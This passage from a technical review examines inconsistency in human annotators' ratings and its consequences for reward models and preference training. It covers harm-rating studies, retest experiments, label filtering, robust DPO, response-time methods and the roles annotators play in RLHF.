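Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between raters in PluriHarms is not just noise, because it depends on raters' backgrounds and on how those interact with the content. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model allowed traits to interact with one another. Some of the rest is surely real disagreement, and some is probably the same person giving different ratings at different moments. Without repeat ratings, the dataset can't show how much there is of each.

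### Are consistent raters harsher?

In the position paper, less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments, so it will not average out.

However, in this analysis they measured inconsistency across requests that shared a theme, such as privacy or child harm, not across identical or even similar requests. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme and divided this by how much that person's ratings would vary across the same number of randomly chosen requests. They count a ratio well below 1 as consistent and interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign that the person's preferences are weak or absent.

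But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues generated versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose the final 150 to cover the whole range. Suppose one rater judges each request by its severity and would give the same ratings if asked again. If every theme includes mild and severe requests, this rater's ratio will be close to 1. Another rater, who gives 95 to anything involving children and 20 to anything involving money without reading further, will have a ratio close to zero, although the first rater judged the requests more carefully.

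The ratio also depends more on the theme than on the rater. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the unexplained variation in the ratio, and differences between raters for about a tenth. We would expect this if the ratio mostly reflects how varied the requests in each theme are.

The limits of the scale may help explain why the more "consistent" raters were harsher. Someone who gives every request about child harm the maximum of 100 has no variation within that theme. A more lenient person might rank the same requests in the same order but score them from 60 to 100, and so seem less consistent. Dividing by each person's usual variation only partly corrects for this, because the harsh rater's scores can still vary on milder themes. The harsh rater may seem less consistent than the lenient one on those themes, so the overall effect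 depends on the mix of requests.

Random answers could also produce the link. Suppose attentive people give an average rating of 65, while a few others place the slider at random. Their ratings will average 50 and have a ratio close to 1. The random raters will seem both less consistent and 15 points more permissive, although they have no tendency to excuse harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. To calculate this, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. But their appendix shows that the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, so it would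 include verdicts that changed when they left out the *more* consistent raters.

Some changes were inevitable because one half gave higher ratings than the other. Any way of choosing harsher raters would change the verdict on some borderline requests, whether or not those raters were more reliable. Small panels also disagree by chance. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, two random panels of five will reach different verdicts about 48% of the time. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the changes were related to the ratio. The position paper leaves open whether developers should filter or reweight raters.

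### Inattention and better noise models

In response to the suggestion that their annotators were not paying attention, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. Their appendices contain no analysis of attention checks, so this claim is hard to assess.

Their own data provide a better one. Large differences were much rarer on the Goldman Sachs requests than on the app and reactor pairs. As with the kidney comparisons, a constant rate of carelessness can't explain that contrast.

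This does not rule out inattention that increases when a request is long or technical. People may also read a technical request carefully and still not know enough to rate it. Someone who does not know what boron does in a reactor can only guess how dangerous it would be to change the amount. Ghafouri and colleagues warn elsewhere that non-experts may produce non-attitudes about nuclear reactors, yet they use the reactor ratings as their main example of constructed preferences. Nobody asked the annotators what they knew, so the ratings could fit either category.

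Ghafouri and colleagues argue that richer noise models would not solve all of these problems. They agree that such models exist, including ones that give each annotator and each item its own error rate. They also accept that if someone chooses one reply over another in 75% of contexts, this can reasonably be treated as a weak preference. But they argue that a single scale of noise cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from sensitivity to wording that an AI system should not learn. They add that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean toward permissiveness.

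The same error rate can have different causes. The proposed categories do not separate these causes, because they depend on the same differences between scores and a researcher's judgment about the content. The argument about permissiveness is weaker because it relies on a ratio that does not measure whether people repeat their answers.

### Repeating a comparison after three days

A real retest avoids most of these difficulties, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small one. The researchers tested whether people prefer chatbot replies that use personal information the chatbot remembers about them. Participants compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to such information and one without. They could rate either reply as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants repeated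 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had originally called one reply much better, and in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had called it only slightly better.

Strength-dependent noise predicts a difference in this direction, and a constant error rate does not. But the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points if all 75 answers are independent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater because the answers came from only ten people. As with other close questions, most of the other explanations also predict this difference.

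The answer scale may also account for some of the difference. A person who first said "slightly better" is one step from "about the same," while a person who said "much better" is two steps away. Moving to "about the same" counts as failing to prefer the same reply, so some of the failures may be ties instead of reversals. In the main dataset, participants called 18% of pairs about the same. If they had given their second answers at random with that share of ties, they would have preferred the same reply 41% of the time. The 59% for slight preferences should therefore be compared with 41% instead of 50%.

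More surprisingly, 12 of the 46 strong preferences did not last three days. This should have been rare if "much better" always reflected a large, stable difference in value. One explanation is that the noise affects how strong a preference seems, as well as which reply a person prefers. Someone who happens to focus on the flaws in one reply may call the other much better, then see a smaller difference the next time. Another is that the question mattered less to the participants three days later, so they judged the replies by different standards. One repeat is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

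## Consequences for training AI on human feedback

For a developer training an AI system, inconsistent answers can be useful information, harmless error or a lasting distortion, depending on their cause.

### What a reward model learns from inconsistency

Suppose annotators compare many pairs of replies in which one reply is always better by the same amount. If they choose the better reply 73% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model will learn a gap of about 1 between the two replies' scores. If they choose it 88% of the time, the gap will be about 2. The developer can tell a weak preference from a strong one because annotators sometimes choose the worse reply. If they always chose the better one, their answers would show only which reply they preferred.

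For the same reason, measuring a strong preference takes many answers. To estimate a gap with a standard error of 0.5, a developer needs about 17 answers if the true gap is 0.5, 89 if it is 3, and 600 if it is 5. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of online shoppers who skip nearly every product they see, so their choices hardly show which products they dislike most.

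The size of the gap between two replies' scores affects how the language model behaves. Developers usually train the model to produce high-scoring replies while penalizing it for moving too far from the model they started with. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the standard result that the best compromise multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two replies start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 1 makes the better reply 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 2 makes it 7.4 times as likely. Misjudging the strength of people's preferences can therefore change what the language model does even if the reward model ranks every reply correctly.

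### Does instability average out?

There is a good case that treating inconsistent answers as random noise often works. If each answer has the same independent chance of being reversed, and that chance is below 50%, the better reply still wins most comparisons. With enough answers, the reward model will rank the replies correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that reversals at a rate of ε increase their bound on the error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 for a 10% reversal rate and 1.67 for a 20% rate. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, a developer could compensate by collecting about 1.6 or 2.8 times as many. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, particularly those where one reply is clearly better.

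This argument applies to systems that learn from many people. A tool that advises one doctor can learn only from that doctor's answers, and in the kidney study, models of the least stable participants made the most errors. The argument also requires reversals to be independent, but several of the explanations for instability imply that they are not.

Ruth, from the earlier example, picks one rule at the start of each session and chooses by life years 70% of the time and by waiting time otherwise. If a developer collects all of her answers in one session, there is a 30% chance that they will all follow the waiting-time rule, however many questions she answers. Collecting answers over many sessions gives the right proportions, but a model that adds up weighted features will blend her two rules. Suppose one patient would gain one more year of life and the other has waited eight years longer.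 Ruth would choose the first patient in 70% of sessions, but the model would probably favor the second.

Preferences that drift cause a different error. An annotator might choose formal replies 80% of the time at the start of a long project and only 20% of the time by the end. If the change is steady, formal and informal replies will win equally often overall. The reward model will then treat the annotator as indifferent, which was true only around the middle of the project.

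A reply's wording can push annotators' choices in one direction. If two replies are equally good but annotators choose the more confident one 60% of the time, the reward model will learn a reward gap of 0.4 in favor of the confident reply. Collecting more choices will only make the estimate of this gap more precise, and training will make the language model sound more confident.

Annotators with no opinion usually don't change the ranking, but they make strong preferences look weak. Suppose 40% of annotators toss a coin and everyone else has a gap of 2 between two replies. The answers from all annotators will together imply a gap of about 1. If everyone else has a gap of 4, the implied gap will be only 1.3, and it will stay below 1.4 however strong their preference is. The reward model will therefore underestimate strong preferences most on topics where few annotators have a view.

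### Keeping only the answers that match

A developer who distrusts inconsistent answers might ask every question twice and keep only the pairs of answers that match. Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let q = 1 − p. If the answers are independent, a person chooses A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability q². Among the answers that remain, the log-odds of A are

ln(p²/q²) = 2 ln(p/q) = 2d,

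which is double the true gap, d.

| True gap | Chooses A | Pairs of answers discarded | Share of remaining pairs that favor A | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% | 73% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 21% | 98% | 4 |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 99.8% | 6 |

Filtering mostly removes close questions. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of questions at gaps of 0.5 and 3, those at 0.5 will make up only 37% of what remains. Filtering also exaggerates the preferences on the remaining questions. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the language model as halving β, so the model moves further from its starting point than the annotators' answers justify.

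Developers could correct for this by halving the scores, but only if every question went through the filter and strength-dependent noise was the sole cause of the conflicts. It would be simpler to keep both answers to every question, because including the conflicting pairs brings the learned gap back down to d.

Filtering works much better against slips. If someone has a firm preference but misclicks 6% of the time, the filter discards 11% of the pairs and reduces the error rate among the rest to 0.4%. To count on this benefit, the developer has to know that the conflicts come from slips.

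The filter also misses several problems. Ruth will pass because she gives matching answers to any question repeated within a session. So will an annotator who is swayed by a confident tone both times, and someone who tosses a coin will pass half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect differences in how people understand a task. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

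Developers do filter answers in practice, though not always by whether repeated answers match. After the three-day retest described earlier, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the comparisons in which a participant had called one reply "much better," which were 291 of the 673 that showed a preference. The resulting model predicted 72.8% of choices by people it had not been trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as a judge without training examples.

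Those figures apply only to strong preferences, so they don't show how the model would perform on the 382 slight preferences or the 148 ties, which together made up most of the data. The slight preferences were less stable, but participants repeated them more often than chance would predict, so the researchers discarded some information along with the noise.

### Repeated questions and graded answers

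Developers can learn why answers conflict by repeating a small subset of questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. If a developer repeated some comparisons within a session and others a week later, a higher rate of conflict after a week would suggest that something about the annotators had changed. Similar rates at both intervals would be more consistent with independent noise.

Repeated answers also allow graded labels. Reward models usually learn from labels of 1 for the chosen reply and 0 for the other. If an annotator chose A eight times out of ten, the developer could use 0.8 and 0.2 instead, and the model would learn a reward gap of about 1.4 between the two replies. Two conflicting answers would give each reply a label of 0.5 and so count as evidence that the question is close.

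When there is only one answer, developers can ask how strong the preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that annotators' stated strength improved reward models, but agreement between annotators improved them more. However, agreement can be low even when preferences are strong, as when 60 people are certain that A is better and 40 are certain that B is.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Several methods assume that some labels are the reverse of what the annotator preferred. Most modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so inconsistent answers affect it in much the same way as they affect reward model training.

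Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every label has the same probability, ε, of being flipped. Let L be the training loss for the label that the developer sees and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Their method, robust DPO, replaces L with

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

If 10% of labels are flipped, this becomes 1.125L − 0.125L′. It is off slightly in one direction for the 90% of labels that are correct, and off in the other direction for the flipped 10%. These errors cancel on average, so the expected loss is the same as with correct labels.

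This correction suits constant-rate error. It can do the same damage as filtering when the noise is strength-dependent, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for more reversals on close questions. Suppose annotators never misclick and choose A 73% of the time because the true gap is 1. A developer who assumes that 20% of labels are flipped will correct the 73% to (0.73 − 0.20)/0.60, or about 88%, and the model will learn a gap of 2. If the true gap is 3 and people choose A 95% of the time, the corrected figure is 125%. No gap can produce a probability above 100%, so training will keep increasing the gap until something else stops it.

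Chowdhury and colleagues say the flip rate can be tuned by testing different values on held-out data. But a single rate can't distinguish questions people find close from questions they answer carelessly. Xu and colleagues use a separate flip probability for each item, which is more flexible.

Tests of these methods have given mixed results. Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO held up better than ordinary DPO on movie-review text and on a dataset of helpful and harmless replies. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested robust DPO on safety data with up to 30% of the labels flipped. Robust DPO slowed the decline in performance, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. Xu and colleagues found that their item-by-item method did better than robust DPO at every flip rate they tried.

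A newer method reduces the weight of labels that seem unreliable. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested it on 19,852 comparisons and judged the results against ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. The new method won 53.4% of the time with 10% of its labels flipped and 55.1% with 30% flipped. Oddly, the advantage grew as the data got worse. Some of the benefit may come from training less aggressively on all the data, particularly since roughly half to three quarters of the weight the method removed came from unflipped labels.

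The experimenters in these robustness tests created the noise themselves by reversing labels, so they could treat the original labels as correct. When a doctor chooses equity on Monday and efficiency on Tuesday, there may be no correct label to recover. Good performance in these tests shows that a method can undo artificial errors, but not that human inconsistency consists of such errors.

### Using response times

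Response times can help measure strong preferences, which choices alone reveal poorly. In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, a person with a drift of 2 chooses the better option 98% of the time, and a person with a drift of 4 does so 99.97% of the time. Measuring the 99.97% rate well would take thousands of choices. But the second person takes about half as long to answer, which is much easier to detect.

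*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* turns this into a formula. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Dividing the two diffusion formulas given earlier shows that

average choice / average decision time = v/a,

where v is the drift and a is the threshold. The researchers took three datasets of real choices and response times, fitted the diffusion model to each participant, and used it to simulate further answers. Algorithms that used both choices and times identified people's favorite options more accurately than those that used choices alone.

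To apply the formula to a pair of replies, a developer needs the average time people take to choose between them. Training data often contain only one answer per pair, so the developer has to estimate this average from other comparisons. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a way to make the result less sensitive to errors in the estimate.

Suppose the average choice is 0.96 and the average time is 0.48, so the true gap is 2 when the threshold is 1. If a developer underestimates the average time as 0.40, the simple formula gives 0.96/0.40 = 2.4. The new method also uses a rough estimate of the gap, say 1.8, which the developer can get from choices alone. People take 0.08 longer on average than the developer estimated, so the method subtracts 0.08 × 1.8 = 0.144 from the average choice before dividing. The result is (0.96 − 0.144)/0.40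 = 2.04, which is much closer to the true gap even though both starting estimates were wrong.

Sawarni and colleagues' method estimated preferences more accurately than a method using only choices when they tested it on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. However, they used an existing scoring model to stand in for people's preferences and simulated the choices and response times with a diffusion model of decision-making. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the diffusion model predicts.

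Two more recent papers extend the approach to groups of people with different preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model given only choices cannot always adapt to new kinds of people, but that adding response times can solve the problem. The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, although people differ in how cautious they are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the threshold from the data, but also assumes that annotators share it. It notes that standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

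Real response times would be messier than simulated ones. Annotators read at different speeds, and a long reply takes more time to read unless they skim it. *ResponseRank* therefore compares each response time only with the same annotator's other times on texts of similar length. This can't correct for interruptions or lapses of attention, which may be common among people who annotate online for pay.

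Response times are also least useful where answers are least stable. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that they added little when preferences were weak. All of these methods also treat a slow answer as a sign of a weak preference and give it less weight. If slow answers instead reflect careful deliberation, a developer might want to give them more.

### Changing preferences, missing opinions and reasons

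If people's preferences have changed, recent answers should count for more. Keswani and colleagues cite a method by Son and colleagues that works this way. Suppose an annotator chooses formal replies 20% of the time in the first 100 answers and 80% of the time in the next 100. Weighting all answers equally gives an average of 50%. If an answer's weight halves with every 50 answers that follow it, the average is 68%, which is closer to the annotator's current preference.

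The method loses information from older answers if the person's preferences have not changed. With these weights, 200 answers from someone with stable preferences are only about as informative as 127 equally weighted ones. The method also gives the most weight to answers from the end of a session, when people are most likely to be tired.

The simplest remedy for people with no opinion is to let them say so. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to surveys greatly changes the pattern of answers. Annotation tasks would need separate options for "equally good" and "I have no view." Only the first is evidence about the replies, and it suggests that they should have similar scores. If a developer combined the two options, a reward model could learn that two medical explanations are equally good just because the annotators couldn't judge either one.

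Because choices alone don't show why someone changed their answer, Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons and for direct feedback on what the AI system should aim for. For example, a developer could show annotators their own conflicting answers and ask about them. If an annotator said one answer was a misclick, the developer could delete it. If the annotator had changed their mind, the later answer could replace the earlier one, and if they were torn, the developer could keep both. Interviewing people takes longer than recording their choices, so this is more practical for a sample of important conflicts than for a whole dataset.

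### Which answer should count

A developer who knew exactly why someone's answers conflicted would still have to decide which answer the AI system should follow. Suppose the health district wants an AI system to make recommendations on the doctor's behalf. The district asks the doctor about equity and efficiency ten times, and the doctor favors equity six times and efficiency four times.

The most frequent answer is the natural choice if the doctor has a fixed preference and sometimes misjudges the options. But six out of ten is weak evidence of a preference, because ten coin tosses would give at least six of either answer about 75% of the time.

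Standard training may not consistently follow the most frequent answer anyway. If the language model starts out equally likely to recommend either policy, and training finds the best compromise described earlier, the odds that it recommends equity will be (6/4)^(1/β). With β at 1, the model will recommend equity 60% of the time, reproducing the doctor's inconsistency. With β at 0.1, it will recommend equity 98% of the time. Developers choose β for other reasons, but it determines whether a slight majority becomes a near-universal rule. Such a rule would be a poor result for a doctor who had varied the answers on purpose to give each principle some influence.

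The doctor's latest answer is better if they have learned something or adopted new values, but an earlier one is better if they have since become tired. Learning, new values or fatigue could each explain why some participants' rules became simpler during the kidney study. First answers are also less affected by earlier questions, but people give them when they have the least experience with the task.

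It is hard to have the system follow whichever answer the doctor considered most carefully, because a slow answer may only mean that the choice was close. To encourage a considered answer, the district could instead give the doctor the relevant facts, point out the conflict and allow time to decide. This seems the most defensible approach for an important policy, but it would be far too expensive for thousands of chatbot replies.

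Sometimes the system should not follow any of the answers. If the doctor has no view, asking again will not produce one worth copying. If the doctor is torn, the system could explain the case for each policy and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

### What annotators are there to do

The right choice also depends on why the developer is asking. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. They can also have authority, meaning that their decisions bind the designers because the annotators represent the public. Coyne mainly discusses disagreement between annotators, but the distinction also helps with conflicts between one person's answers.

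If annotators are extending the designers' judgments, the right answer is whatever the designers would have said, and the designers can overrule an annotator who answers differently. According to Coyne, OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, and used 75% agreement with the researchers as one guide in selecting annotators.

Requiring annotators to agree with designers at a set rate can exclude people who share the designers' values. If an annotator and a designer both prefer the same reply by a gap of 1, and both answer with strength-dependent noise, they will agree only 61% of the time. Designers should therefore check how often they give the same answer when they repeat a comparison before they use agreement to select annotators.

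When annotators provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the goal is to find the answer most likely to be true. A considered answer from an expert may be better evidence than several quick ones. Combining answers from different people can also help. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, the majority will be right 68% of the time. Asking one person five times will help much less if that person has misunderstood the question, because the misunderstanding will affect every answer.

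Evidence about a community's beliefs is different because the developer needs to know how opinion is distributed. Suppose 80% of answers call a joke offensive. The community may be divided, with 80% of people firmly thinking the joke is offensive and 20% firmly thinking it isn't. Or everyone may lean toward calling it offensive but say otherwise one time in five. The developer can't tell these cases apart from one answer per person. Using each person's most frequent answer would preserve the division in the first case but remove the apparent disagreement in the second.

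If annotators have authority, developers have less freedom to discard their answers. Coyne compares these annotators to a small legislature that the developer has chosen at random to represent the public. Removing inconsistent members would change who makes the decision, which can alter the result, as the harm ratings discussed earlier show. Legislators may change their minds before the final vote, and only that vote counts. Developers who give annotators authority should therefore tell them when their answers will become final and let them revise those answers until then.

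Unclear instructions may make annotators' answers unstable. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." Coyne argues that such instructions leave people unsure whether to apply the company's policy, their own standards or the community's. The same annotator could therefore apply different standards at different times. Clearer instructions might solve this problem, but collecting more answers would not.

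Coyne recommends separate training processes for different kinds of question. Designers can decide a chatbot's tone, so annotators can apply the designers' judgments to more cases. Questions about facts or offensiveness call for evidence. Coyne thinks the decision whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy calls for public authority, because it affects people who have had no say in it.

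The health district's question to the doctor combines several of these. How many patients each policy would treat is a factual matter, and the doctor's answer is evidence about it. Reasonable people disagree about how much equity should count against efficiency, and no independent standard settles it. If the district has given the doctor the authority to decide, it should ask for a final decision. If it only wants to know what doctors think, it should ask many of them and report how their views split, including how many doctors were themselves torn.
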